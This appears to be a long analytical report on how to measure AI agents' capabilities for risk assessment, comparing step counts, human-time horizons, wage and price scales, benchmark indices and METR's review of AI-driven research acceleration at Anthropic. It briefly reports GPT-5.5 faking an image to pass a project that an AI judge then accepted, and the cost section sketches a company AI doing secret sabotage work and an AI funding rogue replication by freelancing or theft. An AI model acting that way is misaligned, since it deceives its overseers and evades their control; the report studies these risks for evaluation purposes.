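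The researchers then gave 2025 reasoning models all the words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. The formula implies that GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 2,000. Sinha and colleagues say that success at this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. In more realistic tests, though, between 20% and 48% of the failures they reviewed, depending on the test, also resembled an agent being led astray by its own mistakes.

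*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) compares procedures of five steps with procedures of 95. The share of answers with the right number of steps fell by 57 percentage points for the worst-affected model but by only seven for one of the steadier ones. The models mostly erred by doing too few steps. A constant error rate describes stopping early poorly, because it treats errors as slips that could happen at any step.

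The most direct test of the step theory is Zhao's. In each problem, the model starts with a number, multiplies it by one listed number, adds another, and repeats this with the result. Zhao made 100 such problems, each in a 24-step and a 48-step version with identical first 24 steps, and ran the small open model Qwen3-8B eight times on each version. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. If the error rate per step had stayed the same, about three quarters of the long runs would have been correct to the end, but Zhao's figures imply that fewer than a quarter were.

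A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger effect with 48 and 96 steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers the model had to search in the longer version, although these added only 144 tokens for the first model. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the longer task as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to that of a short task. So the chance of getting a step right depends on the rest of the task, as well as on the step and the model.

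Both models are small and the task is only arithmetic, so agents doing real work may not behave the same way. If they do, it matters for risk, because anyone who can check an agent's intermediate results and restart it from a correct one could use it to complete a much longer project than it could finish in a single run.

### Hacking exercises scored by steps

UK AISI already scores some of its most realistic tests by steps. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. An early version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished in three of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished.

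Under pass-or-fail scoring, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that couldn't get past the first step. The average number of steps completed shows when a model is getting close to finishing, and that warning is valuable because full success can follow quickly. The later version of Mythos Preview finished twice as often as the early one. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, which its Chinese developer later released for anyone to download, finished in one of ten attempts.

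Step scores can also show whether an agent is failing at random or getting stuck on particular steps. If Opus 4.6 had been equally likely to fail at every step, an average of 16 steps would mean it finished about one attempt in five. The probability of finishing none of its ten attempts would then be about 9%, so the fact that it finished none is weak evidence that particular steps were stopping it. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers some support for both explanations. It found that results varied a lot between runs and that agents struggled with long chains of actions after breaking in.

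But the number of steps is a poor guide to how hard an attack is. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a second exercise, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The early version of Mythos Preview never completed it, and UK AISI found that the later version completed it only half as often as the 32-step attack.

Danger also isn't proportional to the number of steps completed. An agent that completes 16 steps may only have mapped the network, or it may already have stolen passwords that a human criminal could use.

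### What counts as a step?

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, and treat this as a property of the task, whichever system attempts it. In practice, the count depends on what researchers treat as a step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses data from The Last Ones but groups its 32 steps into nine milestones. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a test of long exploration tasks, doesn't count taking notes, checking the current state or running Python code as steps.

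Regrouping steps changes how many an agent can complete, even though the agent stays the same. If ten steps, each with a 99% success rate, are counted as one, the larger step has a success rate of about 90%. An agent that could complete 69 of the original steps half the time would complete about seven of the larger ones at the same rate.

Tools change the count even more. GPT-5 completed 2,176 additions one at a time, but an agent that can run code could write a short program and do them all in a single action. Counting the agent's own actions would therefore penalize skill, because an agent that wrote a whole program in one attempt would seem to have done a shorter task than one that needed 50. Counting a person's actions would avoid this, but the person may take very different steps from the agent.

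Human time avoids much of this problem. Ord's model gives the same answer whether one treats an hour of work as a single task or as six ten-minute ones, so nobody has to decide where a step begins. Time also seems to track how much an agent has to do. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that human time predicted how many tokens agents used across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of UK AISI's hacking tasks. Hours are still imprecise, but this weakens the case for replacing them with a step count that researchers would have to define again for every task.

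Agents can also repair their errors, which the simple formula ignores. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of them. Only one step in a thousand then ruins the task, so the agent has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps instead of 69. Repair lengthens the horizon as much as cutting the error rate to 0.1% would, but a test of single steps would miss the improvement. But when Sinha and colleagues told models to check their earlier answers, some filled their context windows sooner, and others made new mistakes while checking.

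The formula is probably most accurate where mistakes can't be undone. A coding agent can fix a bug and run the program again, while an agent that sets off an alarm during a break-in may not be able to try again. UK AISI's exercises don't test this, because they don't penalize actions that would trigger security alerts.

### Where step counts are more useful than hours

Step counts are better than hours for comparing models on one fixed plan, especially when no model can finish it. If evaluators record where each run fails, step counts can also help them tell random errors from a step the agent can't get past. An agent that fails at a different place each time may succeed if it keeps trying, while one that always fails at the same place probably needs a new ability or outside help. A time horizon can't separate these cases, and extending it to tasks nobody has timed requires an estimate of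 the hours.

Step counts are also better for judging a safeguard. Suppose an agent completes a 32-step attack 30% of the time, and the company adds a login check that stops it nine times in ten, cutting its success rate to 3%. The check might add only five minutes to the 20 hours a person would need, so METR's formula would predict almost no change. Scoring by steps would show the effect immediately, but only for the route the testers had in mind, and an agent that can't get past the login check may find another way in.

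## Would cost or economic value be a better unit?

Neither cost nor economic value would be a better general unit than human hours. The wages a person would earn for a task are human time multiplied by an hourly rate, so they have almost all the same faults. Market prices did not predict which freelance programming jobs models could do. The cost of an agent's attempts is worth reporting next to its time horizon because it affects who can afford to use the agent and how often, but neither this cost nor wages or market prices measure the damage an agent could do to other people.

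### Four amounts of money for one task

"Cost" and "value" can refer to at least four different amounts. Suppose a bank finds a flaw in the program that resets customers' passwords, and an engineer would need four hours to fix it:

| Amount | In this example |
| --- | --- |
| Wages for the human work | $400 (four hours at $100) |
| Price the bank pays a contractor | $700 |
| Cost of an AI's attempt | $20 |
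| Value of the fix, or harm from the flaw | $2 million, if a thief would have used it |

These amounts can change separately. A contractor who is short of work might accept $300, and a new model might make the attempt for $2. Neither change would make the flaw easier to fix or reduce the $2 million the thief could take.

Converting hours into wages at a single rate changes almost nothing. At $100 an hour, the logarithm of the wage bill is the logarithm of the hours plus a constant, so METR's curve shifts sideways and keeps its slope. A four-hour horizon becomes a $400 horizon, and horizons double as often as before. If METR has rated a task at four times its true length, the wage bill is also four times too high.

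Using each worker's actual wage might help a little, since faster people often earn more, but the result would still depend heavily on who does the task. The maintainers METR timed on its own code were 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders. Even if the maintainers earned twice as much per hour, outsiders would cost 2.5 to 9 times as much for the same task. Wages also depend on where people live and how many others can do the job, neither of which makes a task harder for an AI.

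### Wages as value in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a practical example of a scale based on wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

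Patwardhan and colleagues calculate a task's dollar value by multiplying its estimated completion time by the median hourly wage in that occupation. The values average about $390 and range from under $9 to about $32,000. They don't measure what the work was worth to anyone, and the experts reported the completion times themselves, though other reviewers checked them.

In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the human expert on 47.6% of tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the top score was 74%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Models won most often on tasks of under two hours, and less often as tasks got longer, so human completion time does help predict model performance here.

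That pattern can't be turned into a METR-style time horizon, though, because a model could lose every comparison with an expert and still produce usable work. When OpenAI had other experts review the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. GDPval's instructions also give the model all the context it needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

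### Do prices predict what models can do?

A price a client actually paid seems more promising than a wage estimate, because it might reflect skill and difficulty as well as time. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) was an early test of this. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes it as more than 1,400 programming jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, with payouts totaling $1 million, or about $700 per job. Prices ranged from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. The best models of the time failed most of the jobs.

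Kwa reports in METR's January 2026 note that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and whether a model succeeded at it. Kwa had expected price to be a decent proxy for engineers' hours and doesn't know why there was no correlation. One possible explanation is that prices also depend on how rushed the client is and how many people bid. Another is that price tracks hours well enough, but hours don't predict success on these jobs. The second would be a bigger problem for METR's unit, but the published result isn't enough to distinguish between them.

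*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it has both a price and a human completion time for each of its 240 projects. The finished projects came mostly from Upwork freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. The freelancers reported the times and costs. The average was 29 hours and $633, and the median was 11.5 hours and $200. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

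In 2025, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with the company Scale AI, also checked whether projects that took people longer were harder for the models. It found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with human time, so it decided against calculating time horizons. Current models can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Fable 5 had only about 38 successes, and errors in the freelancers' reported hours could hide a weak relationship. A decline in success rates as steep as the one METR finds in software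 would probably still have shown up.

Price is unlikely to do much better than hours on these projects, because Brand and Burnham note that the freelancers' reported hours correlate well with their pay. Mazeika and colleagues do offer a score in money, called "dollars earned", which adds up the prices of all the projects an agent completes. The 2025 results show how it behaves:

| Agent | Share of projects completed | Dollars earned, out of $143,991 |
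| --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 |

GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned more. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Manus each completed between four and six projects, so their ranking in dollars depends on which ones they happened to complete. The most expensive project in the set cost over $10,000, so an agent that completed only that one would have earned several times as much as Manus did from six.

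Comparing whole tests doesn't rescue either unit. Brand and Burnham also look at APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law:

| Test | Average human time | Average value per task | Top score, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Perhaps $600 | 30% |
| GDPval | 7 hours | About $390 | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | About $630 | 4% |

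The $600 for APEX-Agents is a rough guess based on Brand and Burnham's remark that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than that. When tasks are measured in hours, the test with the shortest tasks has only the middle score. When they are measured in dollars, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index look about equally hard, yet their scores differ by a factor of seven. The exact gaps between scores aren't very informative, because the three tests use different scoring and the APEX-Agents developers revised tasks to make them harder for models. The gaps are probably due mainly to subject matter, since most Remote Labor Index projects involve images, video or sound, which models handle less well than text.

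### What prices are good for

Prices have the advantage of being cheap to collect for long projects. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and adds that many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for a finished project and a record of its price and hours. A price can also cover work by a team, for which there may be no sensible single-person time.

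But a dollar buys very different amounts of human work in different studies. Work in the Remote Labor Index costs about $22 per hour, and GDPval's wages come to about $54 per hour. Ord, who proposed the half-life model, uses $120 per hour for software engineers in a study of agent costs. So a "$1,000 task" might take about 45, 19 or 8 hours, depending on the rate.

AI also affects prices. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. If clients can get a logo from a model for a few dollars, human designers may have to charge less, and every logo task would move down a scale based on current prices. A model released next year would then seem to have a shorter dollar horizon than an identical one released today. Evaluators could avoid this by freezing prices at some date,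 but the scale would then depend on the market at that date.

### What an agent's attempts cost

An agent's own costs are a separate issue because METR's time horizons are supposed to show the best a model can do regardless of cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord calculated what agents cost per hour of human work replaced by dividing the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% horizon by that horizon. If an agent has a two-hour horizon and spends $20 attempting a task of that length, it costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in five minutes.

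Ord used a METR chart of how far each model's horizon rises as it gets to use more tokens. For people the relationship is nearly a straight line, since eight hours of work costs about eight times as much as one. For agents, the horizon rises quickly at first and then levels off:

| Worker | Length of task | Cost per human hour | Cost of the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | About $10 |
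| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |
| Software engineer | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |

Spending about 25 times as much increased GPT-5's time horizon less than threefold. A time horizon therefore depends on the budget as well as the model, so two evaluators who allow different budgets can get quite different horizons for the same model.

Each model also has a "sweet spot", the task length at which it is cheapest per human hour. The cost at that length ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and near their limits. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, in which case practical uses of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

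The absolute figures are probably much too high. Ord warns that METR seems to have estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of o1, an older model, and that the true costs could be several times lower. Dividing the whole budget by two hours could also overstate the hourly cost of typical two-hour tasks, because the agent may complete those for much less and need the large budget mainly to finish a few very long tasks, which lengthen the horizon.

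GDPval gives a very different number for one of the same models. Its tasks would cost an average of $361 each in wages, and GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper, at 76 cents per task, or about 11 cents per human hour. It beat the expert only 39% of the time, but each win still cost only about $2, or 29 cents per human hour. The two estimates use different tasks and standards of success, but a range from 29 cents to $120 an hour for one model shows that the cost of replacing an hour of human work isn't a stable property of a model.

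Epoch AI replied to Ord that the price of reaching any given level of ability drops quickly, so a high cost may not last. This is a reason to use generous budgets when testing models for risk. If an agent can do something dangerous for $5,000 this year, many more people may be able to afford it in a year or two.

The Remote Labor Index shows how close agents are to earning as much as they cost on difficult work. The Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. If Fable 5 spent its full allowance every time, its 15.8% acceptance rate would put the cost of each accepted project at about $950, compared with an average price of $633. The real figure is lower because the center set the limits so that most runs would stay below them, but it leaves out the cost of checking which projects were acceptable. Opus 4.8 would cost at most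 about $600 per accepted project, despite completing only half as many. Ranking the two by cost per accepted project could therefore reverse their order by completion rate.

Some users already spend far more than this. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent work a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. These figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, which may be well above its own costs. Fortune (2026) suggests that a few people are comfortable running many agents at once while most use them sparingly. The figures don't show that the heaviest users get 12 times as much research done as the median researcher. Given this spending, though, an evaluator who allows an agent a few dollars per task may be testing it under much tighter limits than people set at work.

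### When it pays to delegate

Money is the right unit for deciding whether to give a task to an agent. Suppose an attempt costs $20, checking the result costs $60, and a person would do the task for $400. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, it takes 1/*p* attempts on average to get a success. The expected cost is 80/*p*, which is less than $400 when *p* is above 20%. With attempt cost *a*, checking cost *c* and human cost *h*, the condition is

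$$\frac{a+c}{p} < h \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{a+c}{h}$$

A manager could instead let the agent try once and hire a person if it fails. This costs 80 + 400(1 − *p*), and the break-even point is again 20%, but the savings are different:

| Success rate | Retry until it works | Try once, then hire a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $800 | $440 |
| 20% | $400 | $400 |
| 50% | $160 | $280 |
| 90% | $89 | $120 |

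The middle column is too optimistic for many agents, because they tend to pass a given task every time or fail it every time. If a 50% success rate means that the agent can always do half the tasks and never the other half, retrying after a failure wastes $80, and $280 is the best the manager can do.

GDPval's results fit this calculation. Checking a model's work took an expert 109 minutes on average, worth $86, and the expert's wages for doing the task were $361, so the break-even rate is about 24%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, and retrying until it succeeded would cost nearly twice as much as having the expert do the work. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, which would make the work 1.6 times cheaper with retries, or 1.2 times with a single try. Counting only the computing bill would give a 474-fold saving. Patwardhan and colleagues say their estimates probably understate the savings slightly,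 since an expert would learn from each failed attempt and check the next one faster.

The break-even rate can be used to convert a time horizon into a maximum task length for delegation, but that maximum is often far from the horizon. Suppose an agent has a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, and that an attempt plus checking always costs a fifth as much as having a person do the task. METR's formula gives this agent a 20% chance of success on tasks of about 20 hours, so delegation saves money on tasks shorter than that. Kwa points out that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot. The same agent reaches 98% only on tasks of less than three minutes.

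Better checking would therefore sometimes be worth more than a longer horizon, but it is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work the judge approved was not good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D file.

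Rare but serious mistakes can also cost more than the agent saves. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing GDPval entries as catastrophic, meaning that using them would have been harmful or dangerously wrong, as with a mistaken diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues leave the cost of such mistakes out of their calculation. In the $400 example, suppose the agent fails half the time, the checker misses one failure in 20, and each missed failure costs $10,000. That adds $250 to the expected cost of trying the agent once, raising it to about $520, so the manager should hire a person instead.

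### Costs that someone else bears

A criminal can often check for free whether an attack has worked, for example by trying a stolen password. Without the $60 for checking, the break-even success rate falls from 20% to 5%. Under METR's formula, the four-hour agent has a 5% chance of completing a task of about 120 hours. If costs again rise in proportion to length, an attacker might therefore find the agent worth using on projects six times as long as a legitimate company would. The 120-hour figure is only a rough estimate, because the suite behind the published curves has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

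Many attackers can't get the work done by a human for $400, because they lack the skills and can't safely hire anyone who has them. They are limited by how many AI attempts they can afford. Someone with $10,000 can pay for two attempts at $5,000 each or 500 at $20 each, and many cheap attempts can do harm even if most fail. This is the best reason for evaluators to publish what a dangerous capability costs to use, along with how often it works.

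Cost is much less of a barrier to an AI that a company already runs. If an agent sabotages the company's code, the company pays for the computing. A researcher who spends $7,000 a day on agents probably wouldn't notice an extra $5 of secret work on the bill.

An AI attempting rogue replication would have to pay for its own computers, so its potential earnings are relevant. Based on the Remote Labor Index figures, Fable 5 would lose money on honest freelance work if it spent its full allowance on each project, even before counting the effort of finding clients. A cheaper model with the same skills could make a profit. Stealing could pay much better than freelancing, and none of these tests measure how much an AI could steal.

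Wages and prices are worst at measuring the harm itself. At $120 an hour, the 20 hours of human work in UK AISI's simulated takeover of a company network would cost $2,400. GDPval's most valuable task is worth about $32,000, or 13 times as much, but it is ordinary office work that would rarely hurt anyone outside the company, whether done well or badly. The victims of a real network attack could lose millions of dollars, and the price of the work leaves out those losses because the victims have no part in setting it.

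## Can autonomy risk be judged without a scale of human time?

Evaluators can judge autonomy risk without a scale of human time, and they mostly do so already when assessing the danger of AI speeding up AI research. An index built from many benchmarks can rank models and show trends without anyone timing a person, but its scores mean little outside the index. Directly measuring how much AI speeds up research is closer to the danger itself, but it requires access that only AI companies can grant, and even in its most thorough attempt, METR still used an index to estimate how fast AI was improving.

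### One scale from many benchmarks

Naam calculated benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI developed the index's method with researchers at Google DeepMind, which funded the paper describing it. A single benchmark can't show a long trend, because models tend to reach top scores within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

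The index gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the S-shaped curve that connects them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(C - D)}}$$

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. METR's curve has the same shape, but METR sets difficulty in advance from human time, while Epoch AI estimates it from the models' scores. For that to work, some models have to take more than one benchmark. Here is an invented example in which both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2 per point:

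| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 50% | Not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | Not tested | 50% |

Model B scored 88% on the old benchmark, which puts it ten points above that benchmark's difficulty and so ten points above model A. Its 12% on the new benchmark puts it ten points below model C. Model C is therefore 20 points above model A, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI makes this kind of comparison across all its models and benchmarks at once. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a newer version with better estimates of uncertainty.

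### What a point means

The scores determine only relative positions, so Epoch AI can choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. That is 20 points in about 14 months, or roughly 1.5 points a month. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also treats 1.5 points on Anthropic's version of the index as about a month of progress.

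A point can also be expressed as a change in a benchmark score. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, GPT-5 nano (138.8 points) solved 8% of the problems and GPT-5 mini (142.0 points) solved 19%. Between these two models, each additional point multiplied the odds of solving a problem by about 1.4. On a benchmark that both models had nearly mastered, a point would hardly change the score.

Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number". An evaluator can ask whether a harmful project would take a person a week, but nobody knows how to judge whether it would require a score of 155. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a trade-off in which Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to an outside quantity such as time, but the result is harder to interpret.

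With the index, evaluators don't have to hire baseliners or estimate completion times for tasks that might take a person 40 hours, and they can include problems that no person has solved. The index also works well for comparing a new model with an older one. If evaluators have studied one model closely and found it safe enough, a new model that scores within a point or two of it probably has similar overall abilities, but the index doesn't measure whether the new model is more inclined to cause harm.

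Two models can also score similarly on the index but differ widely in the ability that matters. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers an unreleased "Model 2" that was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on the company's index. On a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. An evaluator worried about automated research would have learned more from the substitution test than from the index. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for a particular purpose and left out some general skills.

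Both the index and time horizons indicate that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Models trained to reason before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. These findings give some support to METR's trend, but training on easily tested problems could inflate all three measures.

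METR now has an index too, called MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues include alongside time horizons in their November 2026 report. One likely reason is that long tasks are hard to measure. An index that estimates difficulty from the models' results, as the ECI does, would be unaffected by errors in human times, though it would still work poorly once agents pass nearly every task. On METR's earlier tasks, ability scores calculated without human times also looked almost identical to time horizons, so an index based on the same tasks as the horizons would be weak evidence that the horizons are right.

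### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure one of the feared effects directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the speed-up came from AI.

METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw staff surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training, computing power and headcount, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies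 give it free use of their models.

METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and it covers only well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
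| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gives two possible reasons the figure is lower when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Only the first would weaken the case for a twofold speed-up.

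Access to unreleased models made a real difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The internal models make that reading untenable, in Mowshowitz's view. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

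The speed-up would have looked smaller if measured by time horizons. METR's version 1.1 gave a doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023, and press accounts of the November update give about 3.6 months, a rate about 1.2 times as fast. The two estimates come from different task suites and overlapping periods. They also cover public models from all developers, so it is fairer to compare the 1.2 with the 1.4 than with the 1.9.

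Points on an index may not represent equal steps either. If points near the top of AECI were half as hard to gain as points lower down, steady progress would appear to double in speed. METR's headline figure therefore depends on how the points are spaced.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speed-up. But the estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of it is a judgment that METR calls substantially uncertain, and other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

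### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

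Outsiders therefore can't check the assessment the way they have checked time horizons. METR published its task results, so ErnestScribbler, Nguyen and Fithian could reanalyze them, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can reanalyze the redacted interviews and training data. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, which seems reasonable given its record, though METR has corrected an error in its time-horizon code.

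Redaction also matters because the public version of a company's case can give a different impression from the private one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

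### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which says when more capable models require stronger precautions, defines dramatic acceleration as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". This definition describes the feared effect itself and uses no hours, so nobody has to decide what time horizon would be enough to cause it.

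Deciding whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold is still difficult. The policy's wording refers to a time before AI assistance, but METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, when AI was already helping with some of the work. It also matters whether one counts all of the acceleration or only the part that AI caused. METR's central estimates give quite different answers:

| Reading of the threshold | Speed-up |
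| --- | --- |
| All causes, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 2.0 times |
| AI's contribution only, compared with the same period | 1.7 to 1.8 times |
| AI's contribution only, if AI had already made progress 15% faster in that period | 2.0 to 2.1 times |

The second row attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, and the range depends on whether one splits the speed-up by multiplying or adding. The 15% in the third row is only an assumption, used to show how a modest amount of earlier AI help could determine the answer, even before accounting for METR's much wider range of uncertainty.

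Cotra, judging from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, thinks the company has already crossed its early warning threshold. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

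METR published that review on November 5, nearly four months after the date it concerns. At the recent rate, time horizons would have doubled in the meantime. Some delay is unavoidable with a threshold based on speed. If the normal rate is 1.5 points a month, doubling that rate adds only 1.5 points in the first month, a difference that could easily come from one unusually good or bad model. Evaluators need several months of new models to tell that the trend has changed, and the company will have been moving faster throughout those months.

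### Surveys, code and research tests

Companies can collect simpler measures more often, such as uplift, the speed-up from AI that the AI Futures Project extrapolates. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that uplift is among the most relevant measures for this danger and that surveys are one of the best ways to estimate uplift. But its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for seeming to claim a fourfold productivity gain while publishing almost nothing about its survey.

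METR (2026) had already criticized another survey, which Anthropic used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of automating research. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR also noted that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests, so in this case testing the model was more useful than surveying the people who worked with it.

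Measures of output are less subjective than opinions but hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree.

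A simple calculation shows why that assumption matters. Suppose that 1% more code raises research output by a third of a percent. Eight times as much code then doubles research output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If AI-written code needs twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code increases only fourfold, and research output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

Uplift still involves human time, since it compares how much people get done in a day with and without AI. But it is a ratio, which avoids some of the problems with baseliners. If AI cuts a task from ten hours to five for a newcomer, and from two hours to one for a maintainer, both have a twofold uplift. In practice their uplift may well differ, but a company can measure it on the people whose work it cares about.

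These measures are harder to extrapolate than to collect. For example, the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through those points reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve that starts from 1% reaches it in early 2027. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it by the end of that year. Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and Anthropic's measure is too recent to have a long record like METR's. The share is weighted by human working time, so errors in estimating hours could affect it too.

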